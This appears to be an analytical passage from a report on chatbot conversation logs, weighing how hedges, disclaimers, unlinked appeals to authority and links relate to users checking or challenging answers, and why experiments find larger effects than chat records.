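
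Much of the variation in replies may also come from differences between users. In an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people's existing trust in chatbots was the best measured predictor of whether they verified its answers. People who knew more about chatbots did not verify more often, but they gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong.

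### Appeals to authority without links

Phrases that invoke research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of the qualifying answers, but written-out web addresses appeared in only 1.33%. Answers with such phrases were hardly more likely than others to contain a link.

The ratio is probably too high. A reviewer who checked about 20 of the detected appeals to authority agreed with two thirds of them, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. Biswas and Lin give a range from 10 to 1 up to 20 to 1 to allow for the small sample.

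The range does not account for links missing from the records. Yan and colleagues removed personal information from ShareChat with software that also removes web addresses, and the ChatGPT and Gemini records don't preserve sources shown separately from the text. Perplexity displays sources with its answers, yet web addresses appear in only 0.5% of its recorded answers, compared with 2.5% in WildChat. If the rate were 2.5% everywhere, the ratio would be about 13 to 1 before any correction for false detections.

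Even by the lower figures, many answers refer to a source without giving the reader a way to open it. This matters for outdated facts because a reader needs to see a source to find out how old it is.

### When the doubt comes before the disclaimer

The ratios don't show that hedges or disclaimers made users question answers, because users' objections could also have prompted the hedges or disclaimers. Suppose a user objects that Wolf is no longer governor. The assistant apologises and adds that its information may be out of date, but still doesn't give the right name, so the user objects again. The study would count the second objection as a challenge that followed a disclaimer, although the user was dissatisfied before the disclaimer appeared.

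Users challenged 34.6% of answers that came right after a challenge, compared with 10.1% of those that came after an accepted answer. Most of this difference is because some conversations contain far more disputes than others, but the order of messages seems to explain about a quarter of it. The model used to estimate the ratios adjusts for an answer's position in the conversation, but not for whether the user had questioned an earlier answer.

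The results for links are another reason for caution. In a version of the analysis with simpler controls, answers with a web address had ratios of 1.73 for checking and 1.86 for challenging, both higher than the ratios for disclaimers. Links seem unlikely to make people doubt answers that much. Assistants may give more links on disputed subjects, or after a user has asked for evidence, and the same could be true of disclaimers.

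### Doubts that users don't type

Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct. A user who replies "It's Josh Shapiro now" may be correcting an outdated answer, but another user may "correct" an answer that was right. A good warning should lead people to question wrong answers, and the records can't show whether that happened.

A user's reply accepting an answer is not evidence that the answer was right. Potts and Sudhof used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in their WildChat sample, and in 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The figure was 50% among those with more than one user message. Their definition of failure includes misunderstood requests as well as factual errors, so these rates don't apply specifically to wrong facts.

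Users may also check an answer outside the chat. In the survey of chatbot users described earlier, looking for more information online was one of the most common ways to check. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* reports that Claude users in a course run by the company said checking usually meant comparing an answer with something external. If the search confirms the answer and the user carries on, the reply counts as accepting. If the search turns up a different name, the user may come back with a correction, which counts as challenging.

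The study also can't show how users respond specifically to warnings that an answer may be out of date, because it defines a disclaimer as any statement about an answer's limits. "My information may be out of date" would be in the same category as "this is not legal advice". A notice below the chat window, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", wouldn't count because it isn't part of the answer. Both collections are public, so researchers could repeat the analysis with only the phrases that mention a cutoff or a possible change.

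### Why experiments can find larger effects

In the experiment with medical questions, first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by six percentage points. Participants had to give a final answer, so the researchers could detect a change of mind that a participant never mentioned. In a chat, the change is visible only if the user types something about it. If a hedge leads six more readers in 100 to reject an answer, but only one in five of them says so, the difference in chat records will be 1.2 percentage points, close to the 1.3 points in the example for uncertain wording.

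Errors in detecting hedges would shrink the difference further. A reviewer who checked a small sample of the answers marked as uncertain agreed with only 72% of the labels. If users respond to the other 28% as they do to unhedged answers, the measured difference will be about 28% smaller than the real one. Many of the real hedges may also be easy to overlook. Answers in ShareChat average more than 1,100 tokens, and a single "may be" anywhere in an answer is enough to mark it as uncertain, whereas the medical hedges opened the answer and applied to its main claim.

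Experiments can also encourage more checking than ordinary use does. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that many participants checked a model's medical answers even when the interface showed no uncertainty. It explains this partly by the seriousness of medical questions and the prominent position of the links and search tool. Someone who asks a chatbot a casual question has fewer reasons to check and may have to open another page to do it.

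For these reasons, the small association between uncertain wording and users' replies is compatible with a larger effect on what people believe and do. It could also arise without any effect, because an assistant may hedge more on subjects that people tend to question. A developer could distinguish these possibilities by adding warnings to randomly selected answers in real conversations and recording whether users then searched for the fact or opened a source.
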